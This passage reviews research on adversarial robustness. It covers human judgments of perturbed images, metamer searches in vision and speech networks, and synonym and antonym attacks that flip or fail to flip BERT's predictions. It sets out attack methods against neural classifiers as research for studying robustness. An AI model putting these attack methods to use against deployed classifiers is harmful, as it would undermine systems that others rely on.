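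ABS predicted the ratings best of nine classifiers, although it had agreed with people on only 14% of the successful $\ell_\infty$ images at 0.3. The $\ell_2$-trained network of Mądry and colleagues came fourth and did significantly better than their $\ell_\infty$-trained network. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

The two studies test for different faults, so a classifier's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other. In Golan and colleagues' study, many images designed to make two ordinary networks disagree looked meaningless to people, so a classifier did well if it reported no digit where people saw none. ABS has an advantage here because it gives low confidence to images unlike any digit it has learned. Tramèr and colleagues' images all start from a clear digit, and the difficulty is recognizing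 that it has become a different one.

Golan and colleagues nevertheless reach a similar conclusion, that a classifier can keep its answer constant over a large budget $\varepsilon$ and still classify images very differently from people. They cite the redrawn digits as one demonstration. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, including Golan, later ran a similar study with computer-generated pictures of animals and vehicles, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Each of the four robust classifiers in the study matched people's choices only about as often as chance on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

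## Photographs judged by people at different budgets

Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the trade-off between the two kinds of adversarial example would extend from digits to other vision tasks once researchers could train strongly robust models for them. The trade-off can extend to photographs only if changes within the training budget can alter what people see in them.

People shown an altered photograph may notice the alteration and still name the right object, may no longer be able to tell what the object is, in which case the true label is $\bot$, or may see an object of another class. The photograph can be an invariance-based example only in the last case. Researchers have measured all three reactions, but seldom in the same study.

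Budgets for photographs are much smaller than those for digits. A colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write an $\ell_\infty$ budget as a fraction such as 8/255, which lets each number rise or fall by up to 8. That is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of the budgets in the digit study.

### Early examples

In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. The edit has an $\ell_2$ size of 19, and random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A classifier that gave the same answer after every change of that size would miss the pineapple. The researchers expect this problem in any dataset with small objects, because a small $\ell_2$ change can cover one.

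An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how much each pixel can change, which makes it harder to cover an object but still allows a faint pattern across the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. People see nothing meaningful in random noise of the same size.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that two CIFAR-10 defences, which aimed to withstand changes of 32/255, were already too invariant, but did not test them. Other researchers had already used changes of that size to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. These examples prove that such changes exist but don't indicate how many photographs they affect.

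### Two attacks with the same budget

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label 25 images each, choosing from ten classes. Some people saw unaltered images, while others saw images altered by one of two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust networks. One attack was meant to fool only the network, and the other to fool people as well.

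Both attacks on photographs had the same budget. The first maximized the altered picture's similarity to the original on SSIM, a standard score of how alike two images look, and the second minimized it. For digits, an algorithm made the first set and a team member drew the second by hand. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Attack on the network only | Attack on people too |
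|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Tramèr and colleagues cite this study as evidence that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people. The claim fits the second attack better than the first, because people still gave the original label 79% of the time after the first attack.

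The study also did not report which wrong classes people chose, but their confidence gives some indication of what they saw. On the hand-drawn digits, people almost never gave the original label, yet their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, so they must have seen a different digit clearly. On the photographs with 36% accuracy, confidence was 3.04, compared with 4.45 for unaltered photographs, so many people were probably guessing at an unclear picture.

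Sharif and colleagues warned that adversarial training with such budgets might teach networks to classify images differently from people. They did not test this. Both attacks aimed to change the network's answer, so the resulting images are poorly suited to finding changes that a network ignores.

### Benchmark images that no longer fit their labels

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, about a third of the one in Sharif and colleagues' study. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues investigated why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled near 70% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They found that even perturbations within the 8/255 budget can change what people see.

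They first trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, to learn how to get the most robustness from a given amount of computing power. Guided by the results, they then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million examples, mostly images from generative models. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 73.71% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a record at the time.

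That left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which the network failed. The network gets about 630 of these wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and marked their confidence as low or high. They later labelled the unaltered versions too. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

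The three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower.

One rater can mislabel an image that still shows its original class, or guess the right label by luck. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

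The invalid images fall into two groups. In a "deceptive" image, the network and most of the people choose the same wrong class. One photograph of a horse, for example, now looks like a dog. Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid images, or about 284. An "ambiguous" image shows no clear object.

On a deceptive image, the benchmark marks the network wrong for following a real change of class, because the photograph still carries the label "horse". The opposite mistake occurred in the digit study, where a certified network earned credit for repeating the old label after people had begun to see a new digit. The ambiguous images are unfair in another way, since they have no right answer.

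Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the scores without the 727 invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Dropping the deceptive images is a cautious correction. If the true label is the class that people see, the network classified those 284 images correctly, and its score rises slightly further, to about 80.1%. Under either correction, invalid images explain only a minor part of the network's failures, because it also failed on 1,902 images whose original class at least some raters could still see.

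To produce the estimate for people, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 attacked images, on which the network kept the original label. They did not show anyone these images. Any invariance-based examples would be among them, because the network's answer does not change on such examples. The study therefore cannot identify images on which the network should have changed its answer but did not, though it can identify those on which the network was right to change it.

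The number of invalid images is also uncertain. Only three people rated the images, all from the team, and they knew the images had been attacked. CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The rule for validity does not separate these from photographs that the attack spoiled. Bartoldson and colleagues sometimes put the invalid share of the test set at roughly 10%, close to the average person's estimated error rate of 9.54%, but the 727 images that failed their rule make up 7.3%.

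Bartoldson and colleagues also used their first set of networks to derive formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the estimate for people, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. The researchers suggest that invalid images explain both limits. That may be right, but the 90% figure is extrapolated a long way from a best result of 74%, and the human estimate depends on attacks that targeted one particular network.

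Invalid images may affect training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues altered the horse photograph with the weaker attack they used in training, and the result looked to people like a horse, a dog or something in between. Adversarial training would still label it "horse" and penalise the network for answering "dog". If this happens often, training at 8/255 teaches the network some of the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues predicted. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as a preliminary result.

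### Robust networks as a guide to human perception

The classic adversarial example adds noise that people ignore, but an attack on a network can also make people see a horse as a dog. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that the effect on people depends on whether the attacked network is robust.

The researchers used ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, at 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked an ordinary network and three adversarially trained versions of it, with $\ell_2$ training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some attacks only had to move the network away from the original class, while others had to make it give a chosen new class. They then showed the altered pictures to 119 people, each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked which of the nine animals they saw.

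The attacks had $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 50, but Gaziv and colleagues focused on budgets of up to 30. Random noise of that size does not affect what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

When attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 used a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed for a chosen animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal at the same budget.

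The 60% is more informative than the 90%. People had to choose one of the nine animals, so the 90% includes those who saw another animal and those who saw nothing recognisable. But people would not pick the attacker's chosen animal so often unless they saw something like it. Short viewing times do not explain the result, because it changed little as viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

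A likely explanation is that an attack on an ordinary network can rely on the network's response to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training removes much of that response, so the attacker has to change features that people use too. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested that robust networks might help automate the search for invariance-based examples in photographs, and these images show that such networks can at least be used to change the class that people see.

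Gaziv and colleagues also showed the pictures to a second network, which they had trained in the same way from a different random start. This partly tested whether the robust networks themselves missed these changes. The attack typically needed about twice the budget to disrupt people's answers as often as the second network's. The robust network was therefore still more sensitive than people to this kind of change, and there was no sign of the excessive invariance found with digits.

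However, this is weak evidence against the 2020 prediction. An attack of this kind looks for changes that the first network responds to, and a second network with the same training probably responds to similar ones. Neither the attack nor the second network would reveal a change of class that both networks ignore. The network trained at 3 was also far less robust than the attack budget of 30 would require.

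### Current budgets and robust accuracy

Researchers still use the small budgets. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives 8/255 as its example of a fixed training budget. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*, taking them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The table gives the averages.

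| Dataset | Budget | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which is 1.57 percentage points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. Removing the invalid images raised the latter network's score by 5.78 points. Differences between the top models are therefore smaller than the error from wrong labels, although the ranking may still be right if invalid images affect all of them about equally.

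Robust models also remain less accurate than undefended models on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel found that they trailed the best undefended model by an average of 12 percentage points, and undefended models with the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 points. These gaps do not show whether the robust models are too sensitive or too invariant.

For ImageNet, Gaziv and colleagues' results give a rough idea of whether the standard budget is safe. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes every one of them by the full 4/255, the $\ell_2$ size is

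$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

In Gaziv and colleagues' study, the most effective attack needed a budget of about 9 before people named the chosen animal 10% of the time. The standard ImageNet budget is below that threshold, so it probably leaves most photographs in their original class. A budget of 8/255 comes to 12.2 by the same calculation, which is above the threshold. A better attack on human perception could lower the threshold, since Gaziv and colleagues regard their networks as imperfect models of human vision.

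### Noticing that somebody has altered a photograph

People notice changes at budgets that rarely alter the class they see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked only whether each one had been altered. Each person judged 50 images: ten photographs, each shown in its original form and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

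People almost always missed the smallest changes, at 1/255, but detected most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Four out of five images were altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have detected every change, but the misses at 1/255 rule out that strategy. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for changes, so people who do not expect an attack would probably notice fewer.

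Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too conspicuous to count as successful, and that robustness to smaller changes matters more. This argument is reasonable when a person checks the images, but it doesn't address whether the label is still right, since a visibly noisy photograph of a sparrow is still a photograph of a sparrow. Reznik and colleagues' 2026 study, discussed above, asked people which class they saw, but it used computer-generated pictures rather than photographs altered within a budget.

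The budgets in these studies are easier to compare as a typical change per colour value. For an $\ell_2$ budget, this is the budget divided by the square root of the number of values. An $\ell_\infty$ budget is already the upper limit on the change to each value.

| Images | Budget | Typical change per value, out of 255 | People's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | up to 4 | most notice a change |
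| ImageNet animals | $\ell_2$ 9 | 6 | 10% of answers name the attacker's chosen class |
| Bird photographs | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | up to 8 | over 80% notice a change |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | up to 8 | 7% of test images are invalid, including 3% that look like another class |
| ImageNet animals | $\ell_2$ 30 | 20 | 90% of answers leave the original class, and 60% name the chosen one |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 25/255 | up to 25 | 21% or 64% of answers leave the original class |
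| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 6 | 28 | 11% or 43% of answers leave the original class |

When a robust network guides the changes to a photograph, people begin to see a different class at a budget of around 6 to 8 out of 255. The budget only roughly predicts how many people will stop seeing the original class. Gaziv and colleagues' attack at 20 moved more people away from the original class than either of Sharif and colleagues' attacks did at 28, though the two studies used different photographs and attack methods.

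## Searches for inputs a network cannot tell apart

Gaziv and colleagues changed photographs in ways that a robust network responds to, so their method could not find changes that do not affect the network. Other researchers look for those changes directly. They hold a network's outputs or internal activations fixed, let the image change by any amount, and check whether people see something different.

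A network that turns 150,528 colour values into 1,000 class scores must give many images the same scores. Searching for these matching images, called metamers, matters because some of them are clear pictures of different things.

### Recombining two images in an invertible network

Most networks discard information layer by layer, so nobody can run them backwards to find which images produce a given output. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose layers are all reversible, so it discards nothing until the final step. Its last layer has as many values as the image. With 784-pixel images and ten classes, the first ten of these values are the class scores, and the other 774 do not affect the classification.

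Making a metamer takes two images, A and B, and three steps:

1. Run A through the network and keep its class scores, $z_s$.
2. Run B through the network and keep its unused values, $\tilde{z}_n$.
3. Join the two lists and run the network $F$ backwards, which gives $x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$.

The metamer has exactly A's class scores, and the method needs no trial and error. A two-pixel example shows how the metamer can still resemble B. Suppose the class score is the sum of the pixels, and the unused value is the first pixel minus the second. A is (1, 0), so its score is 1. B is (0.1, 0.7), so its unused value is −0.6. The metamer must have A's score and B's unused value, so it is (0.2, 0.8). It is much closer to B (a distance of 0.14) than to A (1.13).

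With real images too, the metamers took nearly all their visible content from B, whichever image the scores came from. On ImageNet, pictures of quite different things had identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes. On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues could turn almost any digit into any other without changing the ten scores.

The network's accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks. Its first choice was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. On MNIST, it misclassified 0.39% of test digits. Jacobsen and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the unused values alone, and it misclassified 0.34%. The unused values in the MNIST network therefore contained enough information to identify the digit. Ordinary training did not push the network to use this information, because the class scores were already right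 on the training images.

To check the method where the true label is known, they trained an invertible network on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The network classified every test point correctly. Yet in the planes that contained a metamer, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. This network had learned its invariance from the data, unlike the classifier in their 2019 sphere example, which ignored some coordinates by design.

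Perhaps only invertible networks behave this way. To test this, Jacobsen and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-152 and searched with gradients. They adjusted an image $\tilde{x}$ for 3,000 steps to reduce the average squared difference between its class scores and those of another image $x$:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\big(G(x)_k - G(\tilde{x})_k\big)^2$$

Here $G(x)_k$ is the score for class $k$. The match is approximate, but the images again kept their own content while taking on another image's scores. Attacks that change one image so that it produces another's network values in this way are called feature adversaries.

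Jacobsen and colleagues judged the pictures themselves instead of running an experiment with people. This is a minor weakness when the photographs are clear. A more serious problem is that a metamer which looks almost exactly like B may be B plus a small perturbation, which makes it a sensitivity-based example when B is the starting point. A defence against small perturbations should therefore also remove many of these metamers.

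### Moving towards another image at constant confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found such images in ordinary networks by a different route. Their method starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network's confidence in "goose" stays high. The images that share one confidence value form what mathematicians call a level set, hence the name Level Set Traversal. Each round works as follows:

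1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the direction of travel, $\Delta x$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest.
3. Remove the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$, and take a step of size $\eta$ in what remains:

$$\Delta x_\perp = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

4. Add a small correction against the gradient, which makes up for any confidence lost because the level set is curved.
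5. Stop if confidence has fallen more than a chosen amount below that of the source.

With two pixels, if $\Delta x$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $g$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $\Delta x$ along $g$ leaves (0, 0.8), so a good part of the direct route is lost. A photograph has 150,528 dimensions, and the gradient rules out only one direction. Nearly all of $\Delta x$ usually remains, so the search can get very close to the terrier.

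For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the target, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Although the search path could bend, confidence also stayed high along the whole straight line from the goose to the final image. It dropped sharply just beyond the final image. Since this happened for arbitrary targets, Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region around a source as a star, with arms extending towards images of every other class.

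Ordinary targeted attacks do not produce such arms. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images, each made up of a clean image and an attacked image that the network assigned to the same class, and drew a straight line between the two. The network's median confidence in that class was high at both ends of the line but fell almost to zero in between.

The next experiment compared normal networks with ones trained adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. The "triangle" column gives the average confidence over pixel-by-pixel blends of a source image and two of its final images. The distances were converted from the published root-mean-square differences to $\ell_2$ for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

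| Network | $\ell_2$ distance from final image to target | Confidence at source | Average on straight paths | Average over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 3.1 | 99% | 96% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 11.3 | 88% | 93% | 83% |
| DeiT-S, normal | 4.3 | 85% | 94% | 68% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 17.8 | 76% | 73% | 59% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to real changes. The triangle figures for ResNet-50 support this conclusion, but those for DeiT-S do not, because its average confidence over the triangle is about four-fifths of its confidence at the source with or without adversarial training.

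The adversarially trained networks did better on distance, as the search ended three to four times as far from the target. Some of the final images also contained visible traces of the source. Most people would probably still see the target, though, because a distance of 11.3 is not much more than the budget of about 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues' best attack began to change what people saw.

The triangle is also weaker evidence than the final images, because nobody established the true labels inside it. A blend of one-third goose, one-third terrier and one-third meerkat may have no true label. If so, the network should not be highly confident in "goose", but the blend is not an invariance-based example under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires a recognisable member of another class.

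### Asking people to recognise metamers

For *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), the largest study of metamers with human participants, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise instead of a second photograph. They recorded the values $A$ at one stage of the network for a natural image, then adjusted the noise until its values $A'$ at that stage nearly matched, minimising $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$ over 24,000 steps.

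They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and its values matched the original's more closely, by three different measures, than the values of randomly paired natural images matched each other. If the values match well at one stage, they also match at later stages, but they can differ at earlier ones.

People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised roughly 89% of unaltered photographs. Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the originals, and people could name them. For all ten standard networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

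Experiments with speech gave the same result. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognise words, and asked people which of 793 words they heard in the middle of each clip. People identified the word in about 86% of natural clips, but in far fewer of the metamers made from late network stages, which mostly sounded like noise.

The researchers also varied how the visual networks were trained or built:

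| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Much larger training sets | still close to guessing at late stages |
| Self-supervised training, without class labels | better at some middle stages, close to guessing at the end |
| Training pictures altered to make texture less useful than shape | no detectable effect |
| Random noise added during training | no benefit comparable to adversarial training |
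| Filtering that stops fine detail from distorting coarser layers | large gain at middle stages, little at the end |
| Adversarial training | clear gain at late stages, but still below natural images |

Adversarial training also helped the networks for hearing. It worked better when the training attacks altered a simulated output of the inner ear than when they altered the raw sound.

People see no object in a metamer that looks like noise, so its true label is $\bot$ and it is not an invariance-based adversarial example in the strict sense. It shows only that the network responds to a meaningless image exactly as it responds to a photograph, which is a different failure from missing that a goose has become a terrier. Feather and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that networks ignore things people rely on, but weak evidence about how often networks miss a real change of class.

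Their metamers looked like noise and Jacobsen and colleagues' looked like other photographs largely because the searches started from different images. A gradient search changes only what the chosen stage responds to and leaves the rest of the starting image as it was, whether that image was noise or a picture of another class. Starting from a real picture therefore works better for finding invariance-based examples, while starting from noise does not favour any particular class.

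Each network seems to have invariances of its own that object recognition does not require, and adversarial training removes some of them. If recognising objects required these invariances, other networks should share them and recognise the same metamers, but mostly they did not. Other networks failed on late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 much as people did. Across 219 stages of visual networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

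*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) searched for a single image whose activations match a photograph's in three or four networks, working on each network in turn. Metamers matched at a late stage of a single network were unrecognisable. Those matched across a group of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were recognisable, because an image that matches in several networks cannot depend on the quirks of one. Groups of standard transformers gave poor results, and groups of adversarially trained transformers gave images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability. Lukas and colleagues judged the images with other networks and image-quality measures, not human viewers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since applied the approach to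 graph neural networks.

### Pushing images as far away as possible

A metamer search stops once the values match, so it may find only images close to its starting point or to the original. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), searches for large differences instead. It starts with an output unit, such as the one for "cup", and a reference image that activates it. It then looks for an image that differs as much as possible from the reference at some earlier layer ("stretch") while the unit's response stays nearly the same ("squeeze").

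A generative network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. In each of up to 500 rounds, the method tries 50 lists, ranks the resulting images by both goals at once, and bases the next 50 lists on the best 30%. Because the method needs no gradients, it can work on any system whose responses researchers can record, including a brain.

When the method stretched the raw pixels of images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the resulting images had an $\ell_2$ distance of about 271 from the reference, roughly twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. These images differed mainly in brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects.

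Tausani and colleagues showed such images to 25 people for a twentieth of a second each and asked them to choose from 12 categories. People recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. This advantage shrank as the stretched layer got deeper, because recognition fell with depth for the adversarially trained network but was best at the deepest layer for the standard one.

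They also made metamers with Feather and colleagues' method and gave both sets to other networks. The table shows how often six adversarially trained networks named the right category. Guessing would be right 8% of the time. These networks' accuracy on the stretched images closely tracked people's.

| Source network | Layer matched or stretched | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
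| Standard ResNet-50 | pixels | 99% | 22% |
| | middle | 88% | 26% |
| | late | 12% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | pixels | 99% | 94% |
| | middle | 99% | 86% |
| | late | 99% | 89% |

Standard networks recognised 99% of the late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks in this test don't recognise each other's metamers merely because they share a training method. The 99% figure is higher than Feather and colleagues' human results would suggest, partly because the late layer in this test comes before the network's final stage.

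The two methods give opposite trends for the standard network because one keeps the chosen layer's response the same, while the other tries to change it. Matching a late layer doesn't directly constrain the pixels, so the image can turn into noise. Stretching the pixels has much the same effect, since only the final unit's response constrains them. Stretching a late layer instead favors changes that affect that layer.

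Networks can probably ignore stranger changes than Stretch-and-Squeeze finds. Its generator was trained on natural images and cannot easily produce the fine noise that standard networks respond to. The method also keeps only one unit's response approximately constant, rather than all 1,000 class scores. People who cannot recognise an image as a cup do not necessarily see something else in it.

### What adversarial training improves

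Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already given the strongest reason to think that adversarial training makes networks agree with people. They worked with the layer just before the class scores, whose values $R(x)$ serve as the network's summary of an image. From a source image $x_1$, they searched for the change that best reproduces the summary of a target image $x_2$:

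$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the source, but with an adversarially trained one, it came to look like the target regardless of the source. This held even for targets from classes absent from the training data.

They then limited the size of $\delta$. A small change to the source was enough to bring the standard network's summary close to the target's. The adversarially trained network's summary came close only when the limit was far larger than the budget used in training. This partly answers the objection that its metamers must look better simply because training rules out small attacks. Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but Feather and colleagues later confirmed the improvement with human participants.

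McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) reported similar evidence in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They used networks to predict activity in people's visual cortex and searched for small image changes that would shift the predictions. Changes found with adversarially trained networks were meaningful and carried over to other models, unlike those found with standard networks. But like Gaziv and colleagues' attacks, this method looks for changes that a network responds to, so it cannot show which changes the network misses.

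### The clash with the digit study

Tramèr and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On their redrawn digits, most defended classifiers agreed with people less often than an undefended one did, and raising the training budget lowered agreement further. Much of the conflict arises because the tests hold different things fixed.

Engstrom and colleagues, like Feather and colleagues, search for images with matching inner values, whereas an invariance-based example needs only the same final label. Suppose a classifier gives a clean image of a 3 a score of 8 for "3" and 1 for "5". After someone redraws the digit as a 5, the scores are 4.5 for "3" and 4 for "5". The classifier still outputs "3", but its inner values have changed a great deal, so a search for matching inner values would never return this image. A network can therefore do very well on metamers and still misclassify the redrawn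 digit.

This also reconciles the findings of Engstrom and colleagues with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues. An adversarially trained network can classify some image near a terrier as "goose" even if no image near the terrier produces inner values close to those of a goose image. The level-set search can find such an image because it holds only the confidence in one class constant.

Redrawn digits and metamers also differ in the size of the change. The redrawn digits lie within or close to the budgets that defences are meant to cover, and adversarial training rewards a constant answer within those budgets. Metamer searches have no such limit. Engstrom and colleagues compared whole photographs, which lie much further apart than the typical $\ell_2$ training budget of 3 in these studies, so training does not directly force a network to give two of them the same answer.

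One explanation fits most of the findings. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes in its input. In photographs, changes within the usual budgets seldom alter the class, so the network loses its response to patterns that mean nothing to people and has to rely more on visible features. In MNIST, changes within a budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can turn one digit into another, so the network loses its response to some changes that do alter the class. If this explanation is right, whether adversarial training helps or harms depends mainly on whether the budget exceeds the label-changing distance.

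The account does not fully explain some results. In the digit study, even training budgets below 0.1 seemed to make networks miss more of the redrawn digits, although under this account a small budget should do no harm.

A network's degree of robustness is also a weaker predictor of metamer recognition than one would expect. Across 26 visual networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how well people recognised the final-stage metamers. Most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also compared two networks with nearly equal robustness, neither adversarially trained, and people found one network's metamers much easier to recognise. Adversarial training seems to help through something other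 than the robustness it produces.

The methods also disagree about how the deeper layers of adversarially trained networks behave. When the network had been trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, people found Tausani and colleagues' stretched images harder to recognise at deeper layers. When it had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, other $\ell_\infty$-trained networks recognised the images equally well or better at deeper layers. The second comparison included no people, so the result may only reflect agreement among the networks.

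These studies do not apply both tests to the same networks. A direct comparison would train MNIST networks at a range of budgets, make metamers from each, and test each on the redrawn digits. If the budget is the deciding factor, people should find the metamers easier to recognise as the budget rises from zero, and the networks should begin to misclassify the redrawn digits only when the budget reaches the label-changing distance.

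## Text edits that should change the answer

Text is easier to alter than images. Turning a handwritten 3 into a 5 takes an artist or a search program, and people then have to check the result. In text, replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the true label, while replacing it with an antonym or adding "not" often changes it. A program can look up synonyms and antonyms in existing lists, so researchers can automatically build both sensitivity-based and invariance-based tests for the same model.

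Niu and Bansal built both kinds of test for dialogue models in 2018. Chen and colleagues adapted Niu and Bansal's antonym swaps to two tasks that involve comparing two sentences. In the first task, a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One pair states that employers are still driving and that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT, a language model that researchers train further for such tasks, correctly classified the second statement as following from the first.

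The synonym attack replaced "continued" with "incessant" and changed one "employers" to "employer". The result is bad English with much the same meaning, but BERT's prediction changed to "undetermined". The antonym attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the second sentence only. That sentence no longer follows from the first, yet BERT still predicted that it does, with 99.5% confidence.

The second task is to identify duplicate questions from the website Quora. BERT correctly labeled two questions as duplicates, one about the difference between analog and digital systems and the other about their main difference. It no longer labeled them as duplicates when "digital" became "digitized". When "difference" became "sameness", it still labeled them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92% to 98%.

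The synonym attack may replace every word in a sentence, while the antonym attack may replace only one. Text can therefore show distance-label misalignment, where a sentence with the opposite meaning differs from the original in fewer words than a harmless rewrite does.

### Training against synonym swaps

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and keeps the original label. They trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they ran the synonym attack, which succeeds if the model's answer changes, and the antonym attack, which succeeds if the answer stays the same. They left undetermined pairs and non-duplicate questions out of the antonym attack because an antonym may well not change their labels.

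On MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for the first task, the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from about 36% to 11%, while that of antonym attacks rose from about 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym success rate fell from about 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Smaller training batches made both effects stronger.

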